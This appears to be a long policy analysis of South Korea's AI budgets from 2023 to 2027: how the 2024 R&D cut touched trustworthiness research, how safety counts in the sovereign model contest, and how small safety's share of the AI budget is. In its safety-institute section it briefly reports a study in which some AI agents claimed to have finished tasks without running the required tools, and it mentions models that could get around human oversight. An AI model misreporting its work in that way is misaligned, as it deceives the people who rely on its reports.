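The institutes had little time to choose what to protect. Yoon ordered the review on 28 June 2023, and the science ministry withdrew the 2024 research budget it had drafted. It asked the institutes for smaller plans, and they offered cuts of around 20%. In August the ministry emailed them the size of their cuts. According to Park, in *Concerns grow over gov't plan to cut R&D budget*, it told ETRI to expect 29% less, the chemical technology and science information institutes 28% less, and the Korea Institute of Science and Technology 23% less. KAIST and three similar universities faced cuts of around 10%.

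The 29% figure for ETRI came from a notice, not the final budget. The ministry's allocation plan, announced later that month, reduced the institutes' combined budget by only 10.8%, from 2.4 to 2.1 trillion won. Either the ministry had reduced the cuts, or the emails covered only part of the budget. The second seems more likely, because the emails were about funding for research projects, and an institute's full budget also pays for wages, buildings and other expenses. The size of ETRI's final cut is unclear.

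In December the Assembly added 38.8 billion won for personnel costs at the institutes, well under a fifth of the planned reduction. This money could prevent an institute from having to cut someone's pay after losing a project, but it would not restore the project.

The 28% fall in the institutes' AI research is close to the 29% in ETRI's notice. ETRI presumably does much of that AI work, so its AI projects may simply have shared in the general reduction. 마부뉴스, in *R&D 예산이 삭감됐다는데… 무슨 일이야?*, found that the proposed cuts were broad, affecting 41 of 49 state institutes. The eight that gained all belonged to the council for economics, the humanities and social sciences, so all 25 institutes under the science and technology council stood to lose money.

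This is hard to reconcile with the Yoon government's account of a selective cut. If officials had moved money from weak institutes to strong ones, at least one science institute should have gained. They may still have been selective within each institute, but they had less than eight weeks between Yoon's order and the allocation plan, and probably no one used that time to ask which AI projects improved safety. Trustworthiness research at ETRI would have needed a specific exemption to avoid the cut, and nothing in the plan suggests it got one.

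In November 2024 the government set up the Korean AI Safety Institute at ETRI. The institute was the first Korean state body devoted to evaluating AI risks. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, begins a talk on AI safety with the arrival of general-purpose AI and the growth of OpenAI's GPT models from 117 million to 175 billion parameters (Kim 2025, in *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship*). Much of the older work on trustworthy AI began before ChatGPT and dealt with problems such as explaining why a model made a particular prediction.

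The institute's founding is good evidence that the Yoon government took AI safety seriously by late 2024, but weak evidence that safety research escaped the cut, because the institute opened with five weeks of the budget year left, too late to replace a grant that had shrunk in January. It is also unclear whether its first budget was extra money or came out of ETRI's existing funds.

### The trustworthiness projects from 2022 to 2025

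Korean officials had been funding trustworthiness for some time before the cut. *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022), a guide for developers from the Ministry of Science and ICT and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which writes technical standards, came out of a ministry programme to build the foundations of AI trustworthiness. The ministry's later classification puts safety spending at zero for 2023, but this can't mean that no such work was going on.

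Two research projects run from April 2022 to December 2026, so they may come from the same round of grants. One, at KAIST, develops methods for explaining AI decisions to experts, according to a presentation by Jaesik Choi. The other involves ETRI and aims to build AI that assesses how well it has learned something and uses that assessment to give suitable results. Such a system could pass cases it can't handle reliably to a person, which is useful in medicine or driving.

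The ETRI project also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as safety research. The publications from 2022 on its project page include a paper on lip reading, one on faster methods for a class of optimisation problems, and one on helping a learning system explore. Some of this work may prove useful for reliability. Counting the whole grant as safety money gives a much larger total than counting only papers on getting a model to detect its own limits.

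Seoul National University's Center for Trustworthy AI aims to build a way of assessing AI that fits Korean society and law, and to develop technology to verify the result. The centre's *Establishing and Materializing Trustworthy AI Standards* sets out a first phase from 2022 to 2024, so the cut fell in that phase's last year. The centre survived the cut, though possibly with less money than it had expected, and was still active in October 2025, when its first leader, the law professor Haksoo Ko, returned to the university.

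Ko's absence had nothing to do with the budget. According to Ko's *Initial Principal Investigator's Message*, Ko left soon after the main research began and chaired the state's privacy commission for three years. If the centre produced less in 2023 and 2024, the loss of its leader would be as good an explanation as the loss of money. Any attempt to measure the cut's effect by counting papers will have this problem, and in a field with few centres one departure can distort the whole count.

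The government promised new work on trustworthy AI while cutting the research budget. In September 2023 the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the state would start developing technology the following year to counter false answers, bias and harmful language in large AI models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Industry Growth through 'Nationwide AI Normalization'*. Lee also promised more guides and self-checklists for particular fields, and a system for outside bodies to verify the reliability of AI services. The ministry's plan for AI ethics and trust from the same year, which the OECD's policy database lists as *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), relied on voluntary commitments by companies.

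At least part of the promise came true. In May 2024 the company Saltlux announced that its consortium had won a new state grant of about 4.9 billion won to make generative AI behave more ethically. Asia Business Daily's *AI Ethics and Safe Use, Saltlux Consortium Takes Responsibility* describes a team of computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists, including KAIST's Kim Kee-eung, who later warned that the AI budget neglects original research. The team planned to write ethical guidelines for different fields and build an open platform that any developer of generative AI could use.

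A second new project was to build a deepfake detector that keeps improving as forgeries do. The official call for proposals, *실감콘텐츠핵심기술개발사업(한계도전R&D프로젝트)* (2024), offered it 1 billion won in 2024 and 4 billion over four years. The other three projects in the call were each to get 4.6 billion won. They were a low-power chip, a brain-computer interface for mental illness and pain, and a scanner for illegal drugs.

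The deepfake grant belonged to a programme for immersive content, the Korean label for virtual reality and similar media, so a search of the budget for "trust" or "safety" would miss it. A programme's name can also suggest safety work that it may not include. The Korea Times (2025) reported that by 2025 IITP had chosen ten projects under the heading of human-centred exploratory AI services to do preliminary research on how to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Projects under that heading could include safety research but didn't have to.

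The government's April 2024 plan for AI and semiconductors, *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (2024), made AI safety one of nine technology tasks. It called for methods to explain what neural networks do, remove bias at every stage of development, trace and block deepfakes, and protect models against theft and poisoned training data. It also called for research on alignment, which it described as technology that lets people control and adjust the behaviour of highly capable AI. One example was automating alignment work, so that AI would help control more general AI.

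The same plan listed explainability and bias reduction among the core AI research the state already supported, and robust and controllable AI among the research it wanted to add. The new work was part of the push for general AI, whose main research programme was to run from 2026 to 2030. The older trustworthiness work was therefore still in the government's plans four months into the year of the cut. Research on controlling very capable systems, which is closest to what people abroad mean by AI safety, was largely still to come.

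| Work | Dates and money | What happened around the cut |
|---|---|---|
| AI research of all kinds at state institutes | 95.2 billion won in 2023, 68.4 billion planned for 2024 | Planned cut of 28%; final amount unclear |
| Ministry programme for AI trustworthiness | Running by 2022; amounts unclear | Minister promised more guides and outside verification from 2023 |
| Explainable AI at KAIST | April 2022 to December 2026; yearly amounts unclear | Planned to run past the cut |
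| AI that knows its own competence, at ETRI | April 2022 to December 2026; yearly amounts unclear | Planned to run past the cut, at an institute facing a 29% reduction |
| Center for Trustworthy AI, Seoul National University | First phase 2022 to 2024; yearly amounts unclear | Still active in late 2025 |
| Ethics of generative AI, Saltlux consortium | About 4.9 billion won in total | New in 2024 |
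| Deepfake detection | 1 billion won in 2024, 4 billion over four years | New in 2024 |

The cabinet proposed restoring most of the money in 2025. Its proposal raised the science ministry's research budget from 8.4 to 9.7 trillion won, above the 9.1 trillion of 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's Ministry of Science and ICT Budget, Record High 19 Trillion*. This included 60 billion won for a new living allowance for graduate students in science and engineering, and 183.3 billion won, an increase of 83%, for large research groups that bring several state institutes together.

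Funding for digital research seems to have recovered more slowly, rising 12.9% in 2025 to 1.32 trillion won. If the 21% cut of 2024 went through as planned and both figures cover the same programmes, the 2025 budget was about 11% below its 2023 level. The gap may be smaller, since the Assembly later restored some money. But IITP's grants come from this budget, so laboratories working on trustworthy AI may have waited longer for their funding to recover than the ministry's record total suggests.

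A larger budget also doesn't restart a project that ended in 2024. Its students have moved on, and the team would have to apply again, often under a call with a different purpose. For example, the large groups at the state institutes reward institutes for working together on a big goal, so a small team that had been testing the reliability of vision models would need to find a place in one of those groups.

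### Cut with the rest, sheltered, or too small to see

Safety research was probably cut along with everything else. Every science institute faced a reduction, and the institutes' AI research was due to fall by 28%. Managers at ETRI could have spared trustworthiness work by cutting their other AI projects even more, but there is no sign that they did.

Safety research may instead have been protected because it was labelled as AI. This explanation fits the competitive grants better. AI research grew by about 10%, Lee Jong-ho's promise led to at least one new grant on the harms of generative AI, and the Seoul centre was still active in late 2025. But this evidence mostly concerns which projects existed, and a project can keep its name and end date while losing a tenth of its money and one of its students.

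Spending on safety may also have been too small to show up in the totals. The deepfake project's 1 billion won for 2024 was 0.13% of that year's AI research funding. The government could have doubled such a project or closed it without visibly changing the total. This is compatible with both of the other readings, and it explains why the totals can't be used to choose between them.

If the Saltlux grant ran for four years, like the deepfake one, the two together brought in about 2.2 billion won a year. The institutes' AI research was due to lose 26.8 billion won. Assuming trustworthiness work took a proportional share of that loss, the two new grants would offset its share only if such work was less than about 8% of the institutes' AI research. The published totals don't give that percentage, so a few new projects could plausibly have cancelled out the damage or fallen well short. This is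 only a rough guide to the scale, because there were probably other new grants and universities had losses of their own.

The cut most likely changed who did the research and what it was about. State institutes had less money for AI research of every kind, probably including research on trustworthiness. New money went to consortia working on the visible harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and offensive output. The government had good reason to fund work on these problems after ChatGPT, but they are easier to explain to a minister than why a neural network gives the answer it does. A team that spends two years on that question can't simply pause for a year and resume.

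Project-level records could answer most of this question. AI research is spread over more than a hundred programmes, so researchers would first need to list relevant projects that existed in 2022, choosing them by reading their aims instead of their titles. For each project, the funding agency would need to give the amount originally agreed for every year to 2025, the amount it paid, and the number of students and researchers on the payroll. Unless the list is fixed in advance, new or relabelled projects could hide the loss of old ones.

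The next step would be to compare these projects with other AI projects in the same programme or at the same institute. If both groups lost 15%, safety was cut along with the rest, whereas a 5% loss for trustworthiness projects and 15% for the others would mean that something protected the trustworthiness projects. A separate count of new grants would show whether the field as a whole grew. IITP, ETRI and the National Research Foundation, which awards most basic research grants, should have the data because they signed the agreements and made the payments.

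The science ministry had written a 2024 research budget before Yoon told it to start again. Comparing that withdrawn draft with the final budget, programme by programme, would measure the effect of Yoon's order better than comparing 2024 with 2023. AI was in great demand after ChatGPT, and trustworthiness research might well have been about to grow, so a project that received the same amount in both years may still have lost an increase.

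## What the AI spending surge bought, and whether safety work is built into it

Most of the new AI money went to processors and, in 2027, also to training data. Safety counts towards the score in the state contest for domestic models, but was probably worth only about two points out of 100 in the latest round. The published budget for the far larger frontier model programme lists processors, data and training for specialists, but no sum for testing the model. Developers may still spend part of their public support on safety, but there is little sign that they have to.

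### What the 2026 budget paid for

The science ministry had 5.1 trillion won of the 9.9 trillion won AI budget for 2026, the industry ministry had 1.7 trillion, and the ministry for small firms and start-ups had 0.9 trillion. Other ministries and agencies shared the remainder, about 2.2 trillion. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김돈정, 2026) counts 741 AI projects in 41 ministries and agencies.

The cabinet's slightly larger proposal of 10.1 trillion won included 2.6 trillion for introducing AI into industry, public services and daily life. The other 7.5 trillion was for what officials called the AI ecosystem, which included computing, training and research facilities, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Lee Administration's First Budget] Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI* (2025). The main purchase was 15,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, for 2.08 trillion won. That is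 about 139 million won per processor, perhaps including servers and other equipment.

Software and model development got less than a third as much money as computing. Digital Today (2026) reported that 31 of the science ministry's 192 AI projects were for this work and shared 638 billion won, including 30 billion won for language-model data and 4 billion won for next-generation generative AI.

Ten ministries and agencies also ran a 600 billion won programme to bring AI products to market quickly. Examples in the cabinet's proposal included a mirror that analyses skin and a device that interprets a newborn's cries. A university team studying how AI systems fail would have found little funding to apply for in a programme like this, or in the purchase of processors.

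### What the 2027 budget adds

The science ministry divides its 9.4 trillion won for 2027 into four classes.

| Class | 2026 (trillion won) | 2027 proposal (trillion won) | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier AI models and technology | 2.61 | 5.59 | Processors, training data, new AI methods |
| AI services and use | 1.21 | 1.86 | Free public AI service, AI for regional industry |
| Inclusive AI society | 0.97 | 1.17 | University courses, public training, international work |
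| Three mega-projects | 0.30 | 0.80 | Data centres, physical AI, AI chips |

Processors account for about 41% of the ministry's AI budget in both 2026 and 2027. The 10,000 NVIDIA Vera Rubin processors planned for 2027 cost 385 million won each, nearly three times as much as those in the 2026 plan. However, the 2027 processors are newer, and the two figures may cover different equipment.

The larger change is in training data for advanced models, where spending rises from 30 billion to 800 billion won, or from 0.6% to 8.5% of the ministry's AI budget. 서 reports that this should produce about a trillion high-quality tokens, the fragments of text that language models learn from.

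Another 250 billion won is for the free public AI service, which will run on Korean models. Three consortia, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, won the work in August 2026. A ministry official told reporters that the money would cover renting about 2,000 NVIDIA B200 processors, enough to serve about 10 million users a day. At that scale, ordinary failures such as bad advice or leaked personal data would matter even if the models were well behind the world's best.

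The ministry also proposed three new AI security projects, together worth 175 billion won. They would help small firms deal with AI threats, develop what officials call an AI cyber shield dome, and prepare the means to train security models. Separate funding for developing AI safety technology rises from 7.9 to 15.2 billion won, according to *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다* (장, 2026). This funding grows slightly faster than the ministry's overall AI budget, but from a very low base.

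### Why the frontier model programme costs 4.6, 4.7 or 5.6 trillion won

All three figures come from the same proposal for 2027. The programme has three published parts:

- 3.85 trillion won for processors
- 0.8 trillion won for training data
- 0.025 trillion won for training specialists in generative AI

They add up to 4.675 trillion won. This rounds to 4.7 trillion, the figure in Stan (2026), *South Korea will nearly double AI spending to $16B*, which covers President Lee's budget speech that November. Cutting it to one decimal place without rounding gives 4.6 trillion, the figure 김 uses for the final budget.

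The 5.6 trillion won covers the whole budget class for top-tier models and technology. The other 0.92 trillion appears to include research on smaller and more efficient models, autonomous agents and defences against AI-driven hacking. It probably also includes the 15.2 billion won for safety technology, which 장 lists alongside this research. If so, the ministry funds safety research in the same class as the frontier model but outside the programme that builds it.

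### How the sovereign model contest works

The sovereign foundation model project is much smaller. 윤 (2026), in *"전 국민 무료" 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스*, calls it a 530 billion won project, which would be about a ninth of the frontier programme's budget for 2027 alone. It is unclear which years and costs the 530 billion won covers.

The state supports the teams with processors, data and money. By autumn 2026 a team had about 1,000 processors. It is unclear how much support each team received in total, and therefore how much it could have spent on safety.

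The contest has gone through these steps:

1. Five consortia entered in 2025, under Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. ETRI joined NC AI's team and began work that August.
2. In January 2026 the ministry ranked LG first and dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud had done well enough on the benchmarks, but Digital Today reported that it failed the test of independence. The problem was the weights of its encoder, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and an encoder is the part that converts input into a form the rest of the model can use.
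3. The ministry opened another call to fill the empty place, and the start-up Motif Technologies joined.
4. In August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif after the second evaluation and kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG.
5. A third evaluation, due in early 2027, will reduce the three teams to two.

The second evaluation had five scored parts:

| Part | Points available | Average of the four teams | Where safety could count |
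|---|---|---|---|
| Global benchmark index | 25 | 9.48 | One of nine tests looks at false answers |
| National Information Society Agency (NIA) benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | Safety and reliability are two of seven areas |
| Outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | No separate safety score |
| AI professionals | 15 | 10.53 | No separate safety score |
| General public | 10 | 7.03 | No separate safety score |

The global index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests skills such as coding, scientific reasoning, using banking tools and understanding long documents (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*). The ten outside experts, from industry, universities and research institutes, gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the model's wider effects and contribution (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). The professionals were 49 heads of AI start-ups,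 and 185 members of the public also took part.

SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points, followed by Upstage with 69.9, LG with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8. Motif led on the global index, but the gap between teams was widest in the user evaluations, where 5 points separated first from last. The ministry initially withheld the scores, named the winner of each part after criticism, and released the totals on 27 August, according to 이승현 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*.

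### From the contest to the frontier model

The ministry already had doubts about the contest when it announced the second result. The project's goal was to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best models. Motif's model scored 47 on the global index, compared with 61 to 63 for the leading American models at the time. The three teams that remained in the contest had scored 37, 35 and 31, or roughly half to three fifths of the top score.

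Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister of science, saw growing agreement that Korea should move away from the contest format and aim for a model comparable to frontier models. The ministry considered giving its limited supply of processors to a single developer. The main argument for doing so is speed, because a contest spreads processors over several teams early on and takes time to find a winner.

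A single developer also has drawbacks. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) reported that Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University argued that Korea should treat the abilities of losing teams as a national resource. People who have built a rival model would be well placed to look for safety faults in the winner's, if they still worked in the field.

The 2027 budget then gave the frontier programme its own money. In September, 서 expected the ministry to connect the two efforts after the third evaluation. By October, Bae was planning a separate competition, with the state investing in the winner. The two remaining teams would have an advantage because they would have had the most practice with state support, but reaching the last stage would not guarantee them the frontier work.

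The ministry plans to give the frontier developer 7,000 processors that the state already has, add 8,000 rented ones, and then buy the 10,000 Vera Rubin processors. The total would be 25,000, compared with about 1,000 for a team in the contest. The rented processors appear to belong to a pool for industry, universities and research institutes. If so, the developer could compete for processors with the laboratories that might study the safety of its model.

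### Who gets the public processors

Under the national AI action plan of February 2026, the science ministry is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced processors by the end of 2028, instead of the earlier target date of 2030. The 17,000 processors that the state would own and allocate to the frontier model equal about a third of that target.

The plan also asked the ministry to survey the country's processors by mid-2026 and decide by the end of the year how to allocate the ones the state has acquired. In early December, Ko Byoung-chul was still asking for the allocation rules.

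The National AI Computing Center, a joint project of the government and a private consortium, should eventually make more computing available. Officials and companies had broken ground on it by September 2026, too late to help with the first two rounds of the contest. The action plan recommends opening large state-led data centres to regional companies, start-ups and researchers. It also recommends vouchers for small manufacturers and certain hospitals, and dedicated processors for scientists who use AI.

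These recommendations set aside no share for safety researchers. They could apply as scientists or university members, but would have to compete with people who want to discover drugs or train new models. A safety test may look less impressive than those projects, especially if it finds a serious fault in an expensive model.

The Korean AI Safety Institute has asked the government for a shielded testing facility, cut off from outside networks, with its own processors and testing tools for companies to share. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, explained why in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. To test an agent, evaluators have to watch it use several tools to finish a task, often many times. In a hacking test, for example, they follow the agent from finding a weakness to reaching its target, which takes much more computing than asking a fixed list of questions.

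Giving safety researchers a small share of the new processors would make a large difference to their work. One percent of the 10,000 is 100 processors, which would cost 38.5 billion won at the 2027 price, more than the ministry's whole safety and trust budget of 27.4 billion won. The government could provide that many without buying any more, though researchers would also need people to use them.

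### How much safety counts in the scoring

In the second evaluation, safety featured most clearly in the NIA benchmark. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists the benchmark's seven areas as mathematics, knowledge, understanding long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. The ministry gave the benchmark 15 points out of 100 and did not say how it weighted the areas. If the areas counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 points, and safety and reliability together about 4.3.

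With equal weights, the safety score could hardly have decided who stayed in. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, so it would still have come last even if its safety score had gone from zero to full marks.

The published scores also provide little information about how safe the models are. SK Telecom had the highest NIA score, 13.4, and the average was 13.05. A model with full marks in the other six areas and none for safety would have scored about 12.9, close to that average. The teams probably did much better than zero on safety, but readers can't confirm that from the combined score.

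Teams could also earn credit for safety in the expert evaluation. LG, which had the highest expert score, won praise for its "clear consideration of developing safe and trustworthy AI". But the experts had no fixed number of points for safety, so teams could not know how much they would gain. The experts also checked minimum standards of independence on technical, policy and ethical grounds. The ethical check was about independence, so it is weak evidence that they tested for harmful behaviour.

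The global index measures almost nothing about safety. One of its nine tests checks whether a model gives accurate facts or makes them up. The other eight measure ability, which can increase some risks. For example, a model that is better at coding may also be better at finding weaknesses in software.

Public criticism of the contest was mostly about fairness and usefulness. The academics and businesspeople 서 asked about the third evaluation wanted more varied benchmarks and exact measures of usability, such as response time and running cost. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University wanted models to suit Korean industry, language, culture and security needs. None of the proposals in the article would have given safety a separate score.

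One of them still bears on safety. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University argued that the global index should be a pass mark or count for no more than 20 to 30%, because otherwise public money would go into doing well on a foreign leaderboard. The global index is worth 25 points and safety about two, so a team with limited time has a strong reason to work on coding or reasoning rather than safety.

In the first round, the ministry made independence a condition for staying in, so Naver Cloud could not make up for failing it with good benchmark scores. The ministry could apply a minimum safety standard in the same way. That standard would be harder to write, because evaluators would have to agree on which failures matter and how often a model may fail, but the ministry enforced the independence requirement even though it caused disputes too.

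### What the Korean AI Safety Institute has tested

Kim Myung-joo said in November 2026 that the institute had carried out the safety evaluation for the sovereign project. This is good evidence that the government did not rely only on the developers' own tests. It is unclear whether the results became part of the NIA safety score, went to the teams as advice, or affected the contest in some other way.

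The statement seems to conflict with an earlier one from the science ministry. In August, the ministry reported that the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). But both statements could be true if teams released their models before the institute tested them for the contest. The institute may also have done some of the work after August. Kim said that the institute had taken part in evaluations for Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use, but the models could already have been public by then.

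The timing of safety tests matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't reliably recall a model once people have downloaded it. If testers find a dangerous fault before release, the developer can retrain the model or hold it back. After release, it can fix only later versions and the services it runs itself.

In August 2026, Korea had no legal or institutional channel for testing models before release. In the United States, five leading companies were letting a government centre test theirs, and a White House meeting that month discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most sensitive models. Korea would need a law to require such testing of every developer, but the ministry could make it a condition of giving processors to the teams in its own contest.

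The institute has published very little about what it found. Its list of the 42 models tested from January 2025 to April 2026 gives their names and the subjects tested but no detailed results, as 이 (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. People in the industry thought the institute was reluctant to expose the gap between foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the sovereign project. In June 2026 Kim promised to publish as much as possible unless the company objected.

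That exception is harder to defend for models built with public support. Nine days after announcing the second result, the ministry released the teams' total scores, so it accepted that taxpayers could see how well the models performed, but they still have no comparable figures for safety.

The only Korean model with a published safety result was not part of the contest. In December 2025 the ministry announced that Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The institute had worked on the evaluation with TTA, the standards association. Both foreign models dated from 2024, so the result is little evidence of how Kakao's model would compare with newer ones.

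The institute's most detailed publication, a June 2026 joint study with its counterpart in Singapore, tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out normal instructions. The two institutes used global models and did not name them, so the study provides no direct evidence about the Korean contest. Agents that were good at their work often still handled data unsafely, and some claimed to have finished a task without running the tools it required. The Korean public AI service will include agents, and a high task-completion score would not rule out either fault.

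The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* also gives two examples of more extreme risks that need national attention: models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. It is unclear whether the evaluation for the sovereign project covered either risk. Even if it did, the institute can only provide evidence, while the company and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict what it can do.

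The safety institute had a conflict of interest in the first round of the contest, because it belongs to ETRI, which was helping to build one of the competing models. There is no sign that this affected any test, and the conflict became less direct when NC AI dropped out in January. It could become direct again if ETRI joins a team for the frontier model.

### Whether the developers have to spend on safety

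The ministry's August scoring rules set no minimum for safety spending. The teams' agreements may contain duties that aren't reflected in the scores, and the AI Basic Act has its own requirements for some large models. A good developer would also do safety work without being told to, since a chatbot that insults customers or reveals their data is hard to sell. But this commercial incentive is weaker for rare and severe harms, which mostly affect other people.

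A small share of the model programmes' money, if spent on safety, could exceed the entire separate safety budget. One percent of the frontier programme's 4.675 trillion won would be about 47 billion. But the published parts of the programme leave little money for safety, since 3.85 trillion won is for equipment and only 25 billion is for specialists. Safety work would have to draw on the developer's own staff, part of the data budget, or time on the new processors.

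The government does plan some outside checks. The action plan asks the science ministry to set up a system by the end of 2026 for constantly inspecting the domestic models Korea will develop and use. This recommendation is in a chapter on cybersecurity, next to one for a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, so the inspections may be mainly about attacks. The plan also gives the intelligence service until mid-2027 to create a red-teaming system and a permanent testing site for public-sector AI, covering safety and privacy.

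One can reasonably argue for giving safety a low weight in the contest so far. The Korean models were far behind the leading American ones in August, so they were less likely to have the abilities people fear most in AI. People could already download more capable models from abroad. Extra safety tests might also have slowed teams trying to show they could build a competitive model at all.

But the argument applies to only some of the risks. SK Telecom has already supplied an earlier model from the contest for defence use, where a wrong answer may do harm even if the model is not very capable. The public service is supposed to reach millions of people. Kim Myung-joo noted that the same AI can perform better or worse on safety in Korean than in English, so foreign test results are an incomplete guide to how a model will behave in Korea.

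The argument also weakens if the frontier programme succeeds, because the programme aims to close the gap in ability. In October 2026 Bae had not decided whether to create a special company for the work, so the ministry could still write safety duties into the terms of its investment. It could require the developer to give the institute access before release, reserve processor time for testing and publish the results. This would be easiest before the state hands over 25,000 processors, while the developer still needs them.

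## What share of the AI budget goes to safety

The science ministry plans to spend about 0.3% of its 2027 AI budget on safety and trust. Under other reasonable definitions, the share ranges from under 0.2% to about 2.5%, depending mostly on whether protection against hackers counts as safety. The safety and trust budget is growing, but much more slowly than the rest of the ministry's AI spending.

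### The ministry's own count

박 reported Lee Ju-hee's figures on the day of the October audit. They come from ministry data that sort 9.4308 trillion won of proposed AI spending by purpose. Safety and trust gets 27.4 billion won (about $18.5 million), or 0.29%. Performance and infrastructure gets 6.149 trillion won, or 65.2%, about 224 times as much.

The remaining 3.25 trillion won, a little over a third of the total, is in neither class. It presumably pays for the likes of the free public AI service, university courses and help for regional industry. The ratio excludes this money, but the 0.3% safety share is calculated from a total that includes it. If the ministry doubled its spending on university courses, the safety share would fall and the ratio would stay at 224 to 1.

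Lee's total is 9.7 billion won higher than the 9.4211 trillion won that the ministry announced in September. The difference is 0.1% of the AI budget but more than a third of the safety and trust budget. Officials could therefore change the safety share noticeably by reclassifying one small programme.

| Year | Performance and infrastructure (trillion won) | Safety and trust (billion won) | Ratio | Safety share of the ministry's AI budget |
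|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unclear | 0 recorded | None | 0% recorded |
| 2024 | About 0.64 to 0.74 (estimate) | About 18 to 21 (estimate), at most 31 | 36 to 1 | About 1.6 to 1.8% (estimate) |
| 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2026 | 2.85 (derived) | 20.1 (derived) | 141 to 1 (derived) | 0.40% (derived) |
| 2027 proposal | 6.149 | 27.4 | 224 to 1 | 0.29% |

The 2026 figures follow from the growth rates that 박 reports, 116% for performance and infrastructure and 36% for safety and trust:

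- Performance and infrastructure: 6.149 ÷ 2.16 = 2.85 trillion won.
- Safety and trust: 27.4 ÷ 1.36 = 20.1 billion won.
- Ratio: 2,850 ÷ 20.1 = about 141 to 1.
- Share: 20.1 billion out of the ministry's 5.09 trillion won AI budget = 0.40%.

Funding for safety and trust therefore rises by about 7.3 billion won in 2027, while funding for performance and infrastructure rises by 3.3 trillion won, about 455 times as much.

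The 2024 amounts are harder to work out because only the ratio is known. Performance and infrastructure got 36 won for each won that went to safety, so safety got at most one thirty-seventh of the ministry's AI budget. 강 gives that budget as 1.1424 trillion won, which puts the limit at 30.9 billion won. Safety probably got less, since some of the AI budget must have gone to other things. Performance and infrastructure took 56% of the AI budget in 2026 and 65% in the 2027 proposal. If that share was in the same range in 2024, safety got about 18 to 21 billion won.

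On that estimate, the safety budget barely changed between 2024 and 2026, while the ministry's AI budget grew to about four and a half times its 2024 size. The safety budget probably grew between 2024 and 2027, because the 2024 amount would match the 27.4 billion proposed for 2027 only if performance and infrastructure took 86% of the 2024 AI budget, far more than in either later year.

Even the total for 2025 is uncertain. 강 gives 3.41 trillion won, while 박's September article on the ministry's proposal gives 1.5 trillion. The smaller figure may exclude money added during the year or use a narrower definition of AI spending. If safety again got about 20 billion won, its share was 0.6% of the larger total or 1.3% of the smaller one.

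### Why the record shows zero for 2023

The most likely explanation is that the ministry had no such category in 2023. It was already paying for work on trustworthy AI, but officials who later sorted the old budgets may have counted only programmes whose official purpose included safety or trust, and found none for that year.

The 2024 increase also seems to come more from relabelling existing spending than from new money. On the estimate above, funding for safety and trust rose from nothing to around 20 billion won in one year, when the ministry was planning to cut digital research by 21%. The two new 2024 projects described in the third section, on the ethics of generative AI and on deepfakes, would account for only about 2 billion won of this. There may have been other new projects, but they would have had to be several times larger to account for the rest, so older programmes probably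 supplied much of it.

The later figures also depend on where officials now count the older trustworthiness grants. If officials moved the grants into the class in 2024, part of that year's amount was existing spending that had been relabeled. If the grants stayed under general AI research, the class has left out some safety spending every year since. Either way, 2024 is the earliest usable baseline for safety spending.

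### Whether the final budget changed the share

The Assembly probably left safety's share of the AI budget close to 0.3%, though the final amount for safety and trust is unclear. On 2 December it passed a ministry budget of 29.729 trillion won, 81.5 billion won more than the cabinet had proposed (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). That increase is three times the proposed safety and trust budget. But the ministry's AI spending still rounds to 9.4 trillion won, and 김 reports that AI spending stayed at the level proposed in September.

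The rounded total means the AI budget was below 9.45 trillion won, so lawmakers could have increased it by no more than about 29 billion. If all of that had gone to safety and trust, the class would have roughly doubled, to 0.6% of the AI budget. For the share to be higher, lawmakers would also have had to take money from other AI programmes.

The ministry may also be able to add to the safety budget during 2027. Its budget includes 8.3 trillion won from the new Future Response Fund, and the government can shift part of the fund's spending on its own authority. The ministry's share of the fund is for new sources of growth and for training top scientists and AI specialists. Officials could argue that people who test AI models count as AI specialists.

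### What the 27.4 billion won pays for

It is unclear how the ministry divides the money among evaluation and verification, red-teaming, deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessment, but other budget figures help separate research from the rest of the spending.

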